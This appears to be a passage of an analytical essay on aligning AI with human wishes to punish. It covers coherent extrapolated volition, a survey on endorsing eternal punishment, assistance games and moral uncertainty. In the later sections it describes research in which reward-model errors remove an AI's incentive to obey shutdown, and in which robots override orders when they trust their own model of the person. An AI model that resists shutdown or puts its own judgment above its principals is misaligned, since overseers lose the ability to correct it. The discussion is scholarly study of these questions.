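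But a judge's horror doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge might likewise be appalled by a future in which nobody punishes murderers, and that reaction might also be mistaken.

### What the scheme does with hatred and cruelty

Yudkowsky's paper discusses hatred, though not punishment as such. In one example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody needs to stop him. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalization. It would also find that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve.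 Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation.

The story assumes that the AI can tell which of Fred's possible motives is the real one. Fred's own ideals also make the case easy. If he believed that Steve deserved to die, and hoped to become someone who never hesitated to do justice, then making him more like the person he wished to be would strengthen his resolve to kill.

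Yudkowsky does not want the programmers to prevent this by extrapolating people's compassion and ignoring their hatred. The judgment that compassion is better than hatred comes from human minds, so he wants the AI to find it there instead of getting it from the programmers. He also refuses to build in a bill of rights, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He guesses that people's extrapolated wishes would include one anyway.

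Yudkowsky admits that they might not. Suppose only 20% of people are nice or would become nice under extrapolation. The other 80%, whose wishes he calls "bastard volitions," might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it. He calls such an outcome a real possibility. If it looked likely, the programmers could switch the AI off and try another definition, such as extrapolating an idealized human being with an initial push toward altruism. He would allow them about three tries, because with many more they would in effect be choosing the answer. He also says he wouldn't help people get some things even if everyone's extrapolated wishes agreed on them, and that a CEV could properly refuse too.

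*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later Arbital article, describes a fallback in more detail. It supposes that 90% of people would be content to create artificial people and hurt them. The AI first extrapolates everyone's wishes. The people who helped build the AI, whose wishes it has also extrapolated, then vote on whether to accept the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person that would act without concern for others if it had unchecked power. The same people vote again, and if they reject this result too, the AI shuts down. The article describes this as having some poetic justice, since people who think it is fine to act unilaterally can't object when others unilaterally leave part of them out.

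This filter is designed for selfish people, and R may not be selfish. She might consult everybody, sacrifice her own interests to protect the innocent, and still want the guilty to suffer. Whether the filter removes her wish depends on whether concern for others includes concern for wrongdoers, which Arbital doesn't specify. The contributors might not object to her wish either, because some might share it.

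### What happens to a wish to punish

H's wish to punish in secret may disappear before the AI combines it with anyone else's. Even D's wish to punish openly would disappear if the AI could prevent offenses without hurting anybody, as a very powerful AI probably could.

Even if R's wish survives, the AI won't punish on her behalf if too few people share the wish or too many oppose it. Arbital compares wishes that don't cohere to preferences about pizza toppings. Nearly everyone would agree that the AI should protect them from being turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about toppings, so the AI should leave those alone. Leaving revenge alone is more dangerous, because R could go on punishing people herself. The AI would stop her only if enough people agreed that it should protect offenders.

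Yudkowsky argues that hatred will usually fail to cohere. He notes that Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and such hatreds cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. Suppose, for example, that two hostile groups are equally large, and each person gains 1 unit when the other group suffers but loses 3 when their own group does. If the AI hurt both groups, everyone would be 2 units worse off, so nobody would want it to.

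The argument depends on each group hating the other, but retributive wishes often have the same target. For example, most people Michael Moore knows want the nobleman in *The Brothers Karamazov* punished. Wishes like these add up just as love does. They may still conflict, because people who agree that evil people should suffer can disagree about who is evil, and the AI would have to know whom to punish.

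Offenders have some protection because CEV includes them. Someone who expected to suffer forever would oppose it as strongly and clearly as possible. But the proposal on Arbital is to extrapolate only people who are alive now, and to let them decide whether to consider the dead, animals or other minds. So if someone recreated a dead dictator to torture him, the dictator would have no vote.

### How the wishes are combined

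Suppose that 12 people out of 100 would each gain 5 units from a system of pointless punishment, which prevents nothing and which they want for its own sake. The other 88 dislike it and would each lose either 1 unit or half a unit. (These sums leave out the people it punishes.)

| Rule | If the 88 lose 1 each | If the 88 lose 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Add up gains and losses | −28, so no system | +16, so the AI creates it |
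| Require 80 people to agree | No system | No system |
| Let one person, chosen at random, decide | 12% chance of the system | 12% chance of the system |

Each person is on the same side in both columns, but the sum is positive in one and negative in the other. The result also depends on the scale of each person's rewards, which their choices often don't reveal. The AI may have no good evidence that the 12 gain 5 units each rather than 10, and if they gain 10, the sum is positive in both columns.

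Requiring broad agreement avoids this problem, but it favors whatever already exists. If the system were already running and 30 people supported it, the other 70 couldn't abolish it under a rule that required 80. The rule blocked pointless punishment before because too few people wanted a change, and it would now protect that punishment for the same reason. An AI could avoid this by requiring broad agreement only for hurting people, not for stopping, but that assumes that not being hurt matters more than seeing justice done, which R disputes.

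Arbital also discusses a parliamentary model that Nick Bostrom proposed for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. Each side gets a limited amount of influence and can use more of it on the decisions it cares about most. If a few people care deeply about animals and hardly anyone gains much from hurting them, the few can protect the animals even as a minority. People who care deeply about protecting offenders could get their way by the same means, but so could the 12 who want the system of punishment, since each of them cares more about it than any of the 88 does.

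The members of such a parliament would bargain, and the outcome would depend on what happens if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, according to a note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital article in 2023, each member would then have some chance of becoming dictator. The note credits Thomas Cederborg with seeing the danger in this. Suppose 1% of people would genuinely prefer to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If bargaining failed, the other 99% could expect

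0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than a future with nothing in it. They would therefore give the 1% control of all resources in exchange for a promise not to create Hell. Yudkowsky concludes that bargaining must not start from a random dictator, and that anyone who can't reliably see this isn't smart enough to build a CEV. He says that this may include himself.

### How many people say they would create hell

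If we take surveys literally, it is plausible that 1% of people would want a hell. For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus, Harris and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analyzed the 1,084 who passed their checks. Respondents rated three statements on a 7-point scale. The first was that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever." The second was that the respondent would, if possible, create a system "that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever," and the third was that the world should have such a system.

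The researchers also asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, with 11 options from "not at all" to "forever," and what proportion of all people deserve such pain forever. They called a response "consistent and concerning" if the person rated their agreement with a statement at 5 or higher, chose "forever," and put the proportion at 1% or more.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
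|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More people agreed with the statements taken alone. In the UK and US, 18–20% agreed that we should create hell, compared with 51–57% in the other four countries. More than half of all respondents thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

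The analysis included only respondents who passed two attention checks, said they had answered completely honestly, and gave a valid age. An earlier question asked what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives, and the researchers excluded anyone whose two proportions added up to more than 110%. Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents met all these conditions. Even stricter conditions left 748 people, whose answers were similar but somewhat less retributive. The respondents came from paid online panels, which don't represent their countries.

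In an online discussion of the results, one reader pointed to a table in which a quarter of the Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal pain. He suspected a mistake or careless answers. The researchers replied that the table covered nearly everyone who took the survey, and that after filtering, the 58% figure fell to 10%. The reader took such a large drop as a sign that the Chinese respondents had been less careful in general, so even the filtered data might be less reliable for China than for the UK and US. The researchers had no response times for individual questions, which might have helped identify careless respondents. But they reported that the share of consistent and concerning responses held up even when they ignored the attention checks.

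Clicking at random can't explain the results. Somebody who clicked at random would agree with the statement about hell three times in seven and choose "forever" once in 11, so he would do both about 4% of the time. Carelessness could still matter if people tended to pick the strongest option. Somebody who always did this would count as consistent and concerning, unless he also said that everyone deserves an extremely happy life and the 110% rule excluded him.

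Even a careful answer doesn't show that somebody wants eternal punishment for its own sake. Althaus, Harris and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may see hell as a deterrent. D could support a hell that everybody knew about, while H could support a secret one. Choosing "forever" points toward retribution, because a very long punishment would deter about as well. But choosing "forever" is also the strongest way to condemn evil, and the researchers suspect that some hurried respondents read the question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?"

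The survey also doesn't show that the wish is stable. Agreeing had no consequences for the respondents, and they weren't asked again after hearing an objection or imagining the suffering in detail. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only about half of them also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer. A better survey could describe a hell that no living person will ever hear about and that prevents nothing, then ask the same people about it again a month later. Another reader suggested having a chatbot interview the people who had consistently endorsed eternal punishment and gently argue for mercy, to find out how firmly they held their views.

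These doubts could reverse the AI's decision. Suppose that six of the 12 supporters in our example are like H and support the system only because they think it will prevent crime. The system won't prevent crime, so they would lose half a unit each, like the 88 people who don't support it. The sum is then 6 × 5 − 94 × 0.5 = −17. An AI that took all 12 at their word would calculate +16 and create the system.

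### Wishes that resist reflection

Some people who endorse hell might keep endorsing it however long they thought about it. In the survey, wanting to create hell correlated with sadism (ρ = 0.25) and with agreement with several statements that express fanatical attitudes (ρ = 0.26–0.37), such as that some sources of knowledge are always right and nobody should doubt them. The correlations are modest, but these attitudes may be unusually hard to change.

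Althaus, in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, argues that cruel wishes can survive idealization in two ways. Some sadistic people would get rid of their cruelty if they could, but others approve of it and regard empathy as a weakness. Fanatical ideologies forbid their followers to question them, and many teach that it is good for wrongdoers to suffer, sometimes including everyone who doesn't believe. Althaus also quotes Joe Carlsmith, who asks in *An even deeper atheism* whether human hearts are so different that they would point in different directions even after reflection, and mentions Stalin as somebody we might not want in charge. Carlsmith's question also applies to kind people, since two of them might reach different conclusions after reflection.

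Althaus, Harris and colleagues apply the argument to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). They write that many fanatics wish to be more devout and unwavering rather than humbler or more compassionate, so making them more like the people they wish to be could make them worse. They imagine the leader of a theocratic state who gets a superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. They suggest that an AI acting in his interests might spare him this and change the world to fit his beliefs.

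But the AI could work out, without telling the leader anything, what he would want if he knew the truth, just as we can tell that Fred would want box B without opening the boxes in front of him. The greater danger is the clause that lets people's wishes govern how the AI extrapolates those wishes. If the leader wants only the desires that agree with scripture to count, the AI may have to leave out whatever he would conclude from other evidence. Yudkowsky has the AI check whether Fred wants a desire included before working out his volition, so the leader could exclude his own doubts before the AI considered them.

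Yudkowsky's idea of muddle offers a partial answer. He describes a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. This Fred's volition is muddled, so it counts for less. The same may be true of a leader who punishes heretics because of a prophecy and would be appalled to learn it was forged, but it isn't true of one who would punish them anyway.

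We can't tell from the historical examples which kind of leader is more common. Stalin and Hitler didn't change their minds, but nobody extrapolated their wishes, and they lived among people who were afraid to contradict them. Althaus, Harris and colleagues think that many fanatics are capable of reform. They also suggest that some might agree to learn more when told that, if they were right, more knowledge could only vindicate them.

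### Reasons to expect agreement

Yudkowsky expects people's wishes to cohere more after extrapolation than they do now. Many disagreements come from different guesses about facts, which knowledge would correct, or from poor reasoning, which more thought would improve. Others come from impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were, or from decisions that we wouldn't want the AI to count. Disputes over punishment partly fit this description. People who disagree about long prison sentences often disagree about whether such sentences deter crime, and would presumably stop disagreeing if they knew the answer.

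He also argues that even enemies have a reason to accept the same procedure. Suppose terrorists building an AI fear that they might make a mistake, and ask what advice they would give an American atheist who was building one. The atheist would ignore advice to follow the Quran. But they could advise him not to trust his present opinions, to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. If that is good advice for him, they should follow it themselves.

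Althaus, Harris and colleagues reply that the argument works only for people cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. Yudkowsky assumes that nobody else could build such an AI, but a fanatical group could steal the technology from more careful people. The argument also shows less than it may seem to, because the terrorists accept the procedure expecting everyone to arrive at Islam, while the atheist accepts it expecting something else. At least one of them will be disappointed by the result.

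Some historical change seems encouraging. Yudkowsky thinks human morality has improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and public torture, once common, now horrifies most people. But we judge these changes by the values they produced. People also changed their minds for many reasons besides learning facts and hearing good arguments, so the past is only a rough guide to what extrapolation would do.

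If everyone's wishes converged, they might favor punishment over mercy. People who supported a punishment only to deter would stop supporting it if they learned that it prevented nothing, but retributivists would have no reason to change their minds. If extrapolation brought most people to Moore's retributivist view, the wish to punish would cohere.

### Agreeing on rules instead of combining wishes

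*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI shouldn't aim to satisfy people's combined preferences. It proposes that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate these standards. Many AI systems would then follow different rules for different purposes, instead of one powerful system pursuing the preferences of all humanity.

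One of their reasons is that people construct preferences from their values and reasons for acting, so preferences vary with the context. Another is that the usual theory of rational choice covers how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that adding up preferences confuses what people want all things considered with what they think a particular norm requires. R may want a customer who cheated her to suffer, but still judge that a company's AI shouldn't punish customers in secret.

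Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI to move that customer quietly to the back of every queue. An AI that served her preferences would have to know whether she is R or H, and one that served everyone's would also have to compare her gain with the customer's loss. But the people affected could agree on a rule that the AI may penalize customers only if it tells them and gives the reason. The AI could follow this rule without knowing why anyone wanted to punish. People who want to deter wrongdoing or make offenders understand what they did wrong could accept it, because secret penalties do neither. Customers would get a chance to object. R would lose some satisfaction, but she could still punish openly.

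Such agreements are harder to reach when people disagree about punishment. The people writing rules for a court's AI would have to decide whether giving offenders what they deserve is a good enough reason for a longer sentence, and retributivists would have no reason to give up their view that it is. Somebody also has to decide who takes part. Althaus, Harris and colleagues warn that aligning AI with principles helps only if reasonable people choose the principles, because fanatics could choose a holy book or *Mein Kampf*.

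Negotiators also act on their present mistakes. An H who helped write the rules might insist on penalties that prevent nothing because she believes they keep her safe, and the others might give in to get an agreement. CEV is meant to correct this kind of error, but it requires an AI to predict what people would want after changes that none of them has gone through. Negotiators, by contrast, can speak for themselves and reopen the agreement when they learn that a penalty isn't working.

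## Acting while the motive is undecided

Even an AI that serves only one victim may have to act before it knows why she punishes. As before, paying 1 unit to punish the offender who is leaving the country brings her a net gain of 1 if she is R (retribution) and a net loss of 1 if she is H (deterrence heuristic). Suppose these are the only candidates, and let p be the probability that she is R. The expected gain from punishing is

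p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

If p is 0.6, the expected gain is 0.2, so punishing looks slightly better than doing nothing.

If the AI could first find out which she is, it would punish only if she is R. Its average payoff would be 0.6 minus any loss from the delay, so waiting is better than acting now if that loss is less than 0.4. In general, finding out is worth the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is largest when p is one half and close to zero when the AI is nearly sure. The AI may also lose its chance to punish while it waits. At a p of 0.6, waiting is still better if the probability of losing that chance is below two-thirds and the delay causes no other loss.

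Weaker evidence is worth less. A test that was right 80% of the time would let the AI earn 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4, so it would be worth up to 0.2. A test that was right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because a result favoring H would only make the odds even, and the AI would have no reason to change its decision.

### Waiting for an answer that may not come

This calculation assumes that something could reveal her motive. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which studies AI systems that must act before they know their goal, makes the same assumption. In its model, the system learns the true reward function after some time, because a person can communicate all of it in a single turn.

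An AI can wait for the answers to some questions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a retailer that can refund a customer, refuse, or have the product shipped back for inspection. Shipping costs 2 euros. The inspection shows whether the product was defective, but not whether an employee who wants to penalize lying customers is R or H.

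Watching the victim punish in secret again wouldn't help, because it is equally likely under R and H. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a robot in this position keeps its initial beliefs. Our AI would stay at 0.6 however long it waited, and if the offender left in the meantime, waiting would amount to a decision not to punish.

The value of 0.6 also depends on an assumption about how likely each planner is, which is the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. A p of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2 in favor of R. If another AI had the same records but thought deterrence heuristics were twice as common, its odds would be 3 to 4, which gives a p of about 0.43 and an expected gain of −0.14, so it would refrain.

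### What different rules recommend

An AI that can't determine a person's motive for punishing needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty. The table compares four rules for secret punishment, including cases where the AI would give up less to punish than the victim would.

| Rule | p = 0.6, price 1 | p = 0.3, price 1 | p = 0.3, price 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected value | Punish | Refrain | Punish |
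| Minimize worst-case regret | Punish 50% of the time | Punish 50% of the time | Punish 80% of the time |
| Act only if R and H would both gain | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |
| Ask her and obey | Punish 73% of the time | Punish 73% of the time | Punish 83% of the time |

Maximizing expected value is the only one of these rules that uses p. The expected gain is 2p minus the price, so the lower the price, the less likely R has to be for the AI to punish. If the price were zero, the AI would punish whenever there was any chance that the victim wanted retribution, because H would lose nothing. The rule also depends on ruling out the reversed explanations, in which a victim consistently acts against her own wishes. If the AI considered every explanation and its reverse equally likely, the expected gain from any action would be zero.

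*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines minimax regret for an AI that knows only which reward functions are possible. A policy's regret is its shortfall from the best policy, and the AI picks the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest. At a price of 1, the AI again tosses a coin, which limits its expected regret to 0.5 whether she is R or H. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same pattern in decisions about whom to treat. Its rule randomizes when a treatment might either help or harm, and stops once the data show which.

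A coin toss is hard to defend to two offenders who did the same thing when only one is punished. Under this rule, the AI would also keep tossing the coin even if it were 99% sure that the victim was H. Someone also has to choose which reward functions count as possible, because if all of them do, no policy can rule out at least half of the worst possible regret.

If the AI acts only when R and H would both gain, it can punish in the open, where punishment deters, but not in secret. This seems sensible, but the rule also depends on excluding the reversed explanations, because no action could benefit both a victim and someone with the opposite preferences. The rule also favors whatever already exists, such as shop software that moves cheating customers to the back of the queue, just as requiring many people to agree would.

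The victim herself may be unable to say whether she prefers revenge or mercy. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person choosing between options she can't compare will look irrational to an AI, because she may choose differently each time. If she punished half the time, an AI that assumed noisy rationality would conclude that she was indifferent. It could check this by making punishment 1 unit cheaper. An indifferent victim would then punish 73% of the time, while one who couldn't compare the options might not change at all. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly criticizes AI systems that are uncertain which utility function a person has for still assuming that she has one.

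### Asking the victim

Deferring to the victim seems the most natural way to respect her wishes. Researchers study this idea with assistance games, in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows, and the AI has to infer it from her actions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions. But in the version studied in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant's policy assigns a response to each action it might observe, so two people who take the same action get the same response, even if they want different things.

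In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. If she approves exactly those actions that benefit her, proposing is never worse than the alternatives. With p at 0.6, proposing punishment to such a victim would be worth 0.6, which is 0.4 more than punishing without asking, and her answer would also reveal her motive.

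Our victim, however, approves 73% of the time whether she is R or H. Proposing is then worth only 0.73 × 0.2, or about 0.15, so the AI would do better to punish without asking. For a robot whose beliefs about an action's value follow a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

incentive to ask = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's beliefs. The slope measures how much more likely the person is to approve as the action becomes more valuable to her. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Our example has only two possible values, but the same reasoning applies. Her approval doesn't depend on what punishment is worth to her, so the first term is zero. The second is 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.05, which is what the AI would lose by asking.

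Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. That case differs from the victim's because the car has the correct destination, while the AI doesn't know what the victim wants and would ignore her only because her answer gives it no information.

An AI with a worse model of her would ask. If it assumed that all mistakes were random, it would expect her to approve 73% of the time if she gained and 27% if she lost. It would value asking at 0.33, although asking is worth 0.15. A wrong model can also have the opposite effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents cases in which errors in an AI's reward model remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey suggests looking for systems whose obedience depends on less, such as one small module that somebody has checked.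 Such a module could stop the AI from punishing anyone without the victim's approval. She would keep control of the AI, but H would still approve most of the secret punishments that do her no good.

An AI that understands a person well can serve her less well by always obeying her. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot with a correct model of a person does at least as well by acting on its best estimate of what she wants as by following every order. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot may do worse than one that simply obeys. An AI that had never considered retribution would treat R's secret punishments as mistakes and refuse to carry them out.

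In simulations by Milli and colleagues, including irrelevant considerations in the robot's model was much safer than omitting relevant ones, because the robot learned to ignore what didn't matter. But the simulated people made only random mistakes. With H, including retribution would lead the AI to mistake her for R. Milli and colleagues also propose that a robot obey for a trial period and check whether the orders fit its model. H's orders would pass this check, because the hypothesis that she is R fits them perfectly.

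The victim could help by choosing actions that reveal what she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate this with a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. If the robot is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, and interprets the person's moves as if she were building alone, she may have no move that corrects it. If the robot expects her to choose moves that signal her goal, and she does, it can identify the shape in one step. The victim could likewise say that she only wants to be safe.

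This works only if people know their goals, and the men in Crockett and colleagues' experiment may not have known theirs. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who learn what they like by trying things, while a robot sees only their choices. The researchers find that people who do better on their own aren't always easier to help, because the choices of people who do worse may reveal more about what they have experienced. An AI would learn more from a victim who tried secret punishment and gave it up than from one who never varied her behavior.

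### Whether the offender deserves it

An AI that was sure the victim wanted retribution could still doubt that the offender deserved it. Kolber (2018) argues in *Punishment and Moral Risk* that retributivists should have such doubts too. To justify a particular punishment, they have to accept at least nine propositions, including that people have free will, that suffering is a fitting response to wrongdoing, that the accused committed the offense, and that his punishment is proportional. If they are 95% sure of each proposition, given the earlier ones, they can be only 63% sure of all nine (0.95⁹).

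Yet most retributivists think it far worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go, and they want proof of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. People often put that standard at 90%, 95% or 99%. Kolber sees no good reason for retributivists to accept more doubt about free will than about guilt, since a mistake about either means punishing someone who doesn't deserve it. To be 95% sure overall, they would have to be about 99.5% sure of each proposition.

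Retributivists might answer that they set a high standard of proof for guilt to make up for their other doubts. Kolber grants that this has some force. But if they are 75% sure of everything except guilt, even perfect proof of guilt can't raise their overall confidence above 75%.

Another reply is that failing to give people what they deserve is also a wrong. In *How Much Certainty Do We Need To Punish?*, a dialogue responding to Kolber, Flanders argues that this wrong can sometimes outweigh the risk of punishing the innocent. He also thinks we can be surer about a particular case than about the philosophy behind it. He is confident that Bernie Madoff, who cheated investors out of their savings, deserves to suffer for it. But he believes courts should protect the public instead of trying to achieve justice, so he still agrees with Kolber's conclusion.

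A retributivist who is 63% sure that someone deserves punishment should punish only if punishing an undeserving person is less than about 1.7 times (0.63/0.37) as bad as sparing a deserving one. If it is 10 times as bad, she has to be 91% sure. The reply therefore works for someone who thinks the two wrongs are almost equally bad, or who is as confident about most offenders as Flanders is about Madoff.

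Kolber thinks consequentialists are less vulnerable to moral doubt because failing to punish may also cause harm. But when a secret punishment can't prevent anything, consequentialists have no such harm to weigh against it.

These doubts can change what the AI should do for R. She gains 2 units from punishing someone who deserves it. At a 63% chance that he does, her expected net gain is 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26. If p is 0.6, the AI's expected gain is 0.6 × 0.26 − 0.4 = −0.24, so it should refrain. Kolber also imagines a staunch retributivist who is 99% sure of each proposition, and so 91% sure overall. At 91%, the expected gain would be +0.09, and the AI should punish. Whose confidence the AI should use depends on whether R wants the offender to deserve his punishment or only needs to believe that he does.

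### Counting the offender's loss

So far, these sums have left out what the offender loses. Suppose he loses 3 units, and the AI counts a share w of that loss. If we set aside doubts about what he deserves, the expected gain from punishing in secret is

2p − price − 3w.

If p is 0.6 and the price is 1, the AI should refrain from punishing when w is above about 0.07. Even if punishment were free, it should refrain when w is above 0.4, so a low price would no longer always lead it to punish.

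The offender's suffering seems to justify leaning toward restraint, because he loses 3 units whatever the victim's motive, while she gains only if she is R. Sparing him puts nobody else at risk, since the punishment prevents nothing.

However, R may not share the value this argument relies on. She wants him to suffer, so an AI that counts his suffering as a loss limits what it will do for her, even if it understands her wishes perfectly. If it were certain that she was R, it would still refuse at a price of 1 whenever w was above one-third. Kolber notes that some retributivists consider deserved suffering good in itself, and they would reject any positive w for an offender who deserved to suffer.

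They would presumably agree that undeserved suffering is bad. If R is 63% sure that the offender deserves his punishment, she should see a 37% chance that he would lose 3 units undeservedly. If she counts such a loss in full, the expected undeserved loss is 1.1 units, which is more than the 0.26 she expects to gain. Her own values then give her a reason for restraint.

An R who lacks such doubts, or doesn't care about them, has no such reason. If the AI still refuses to punish for her, it is refusing for the offender's sake and should say so, instead of claiming that she doesn't really want him punished. She can then dispute how much his suffering should count.
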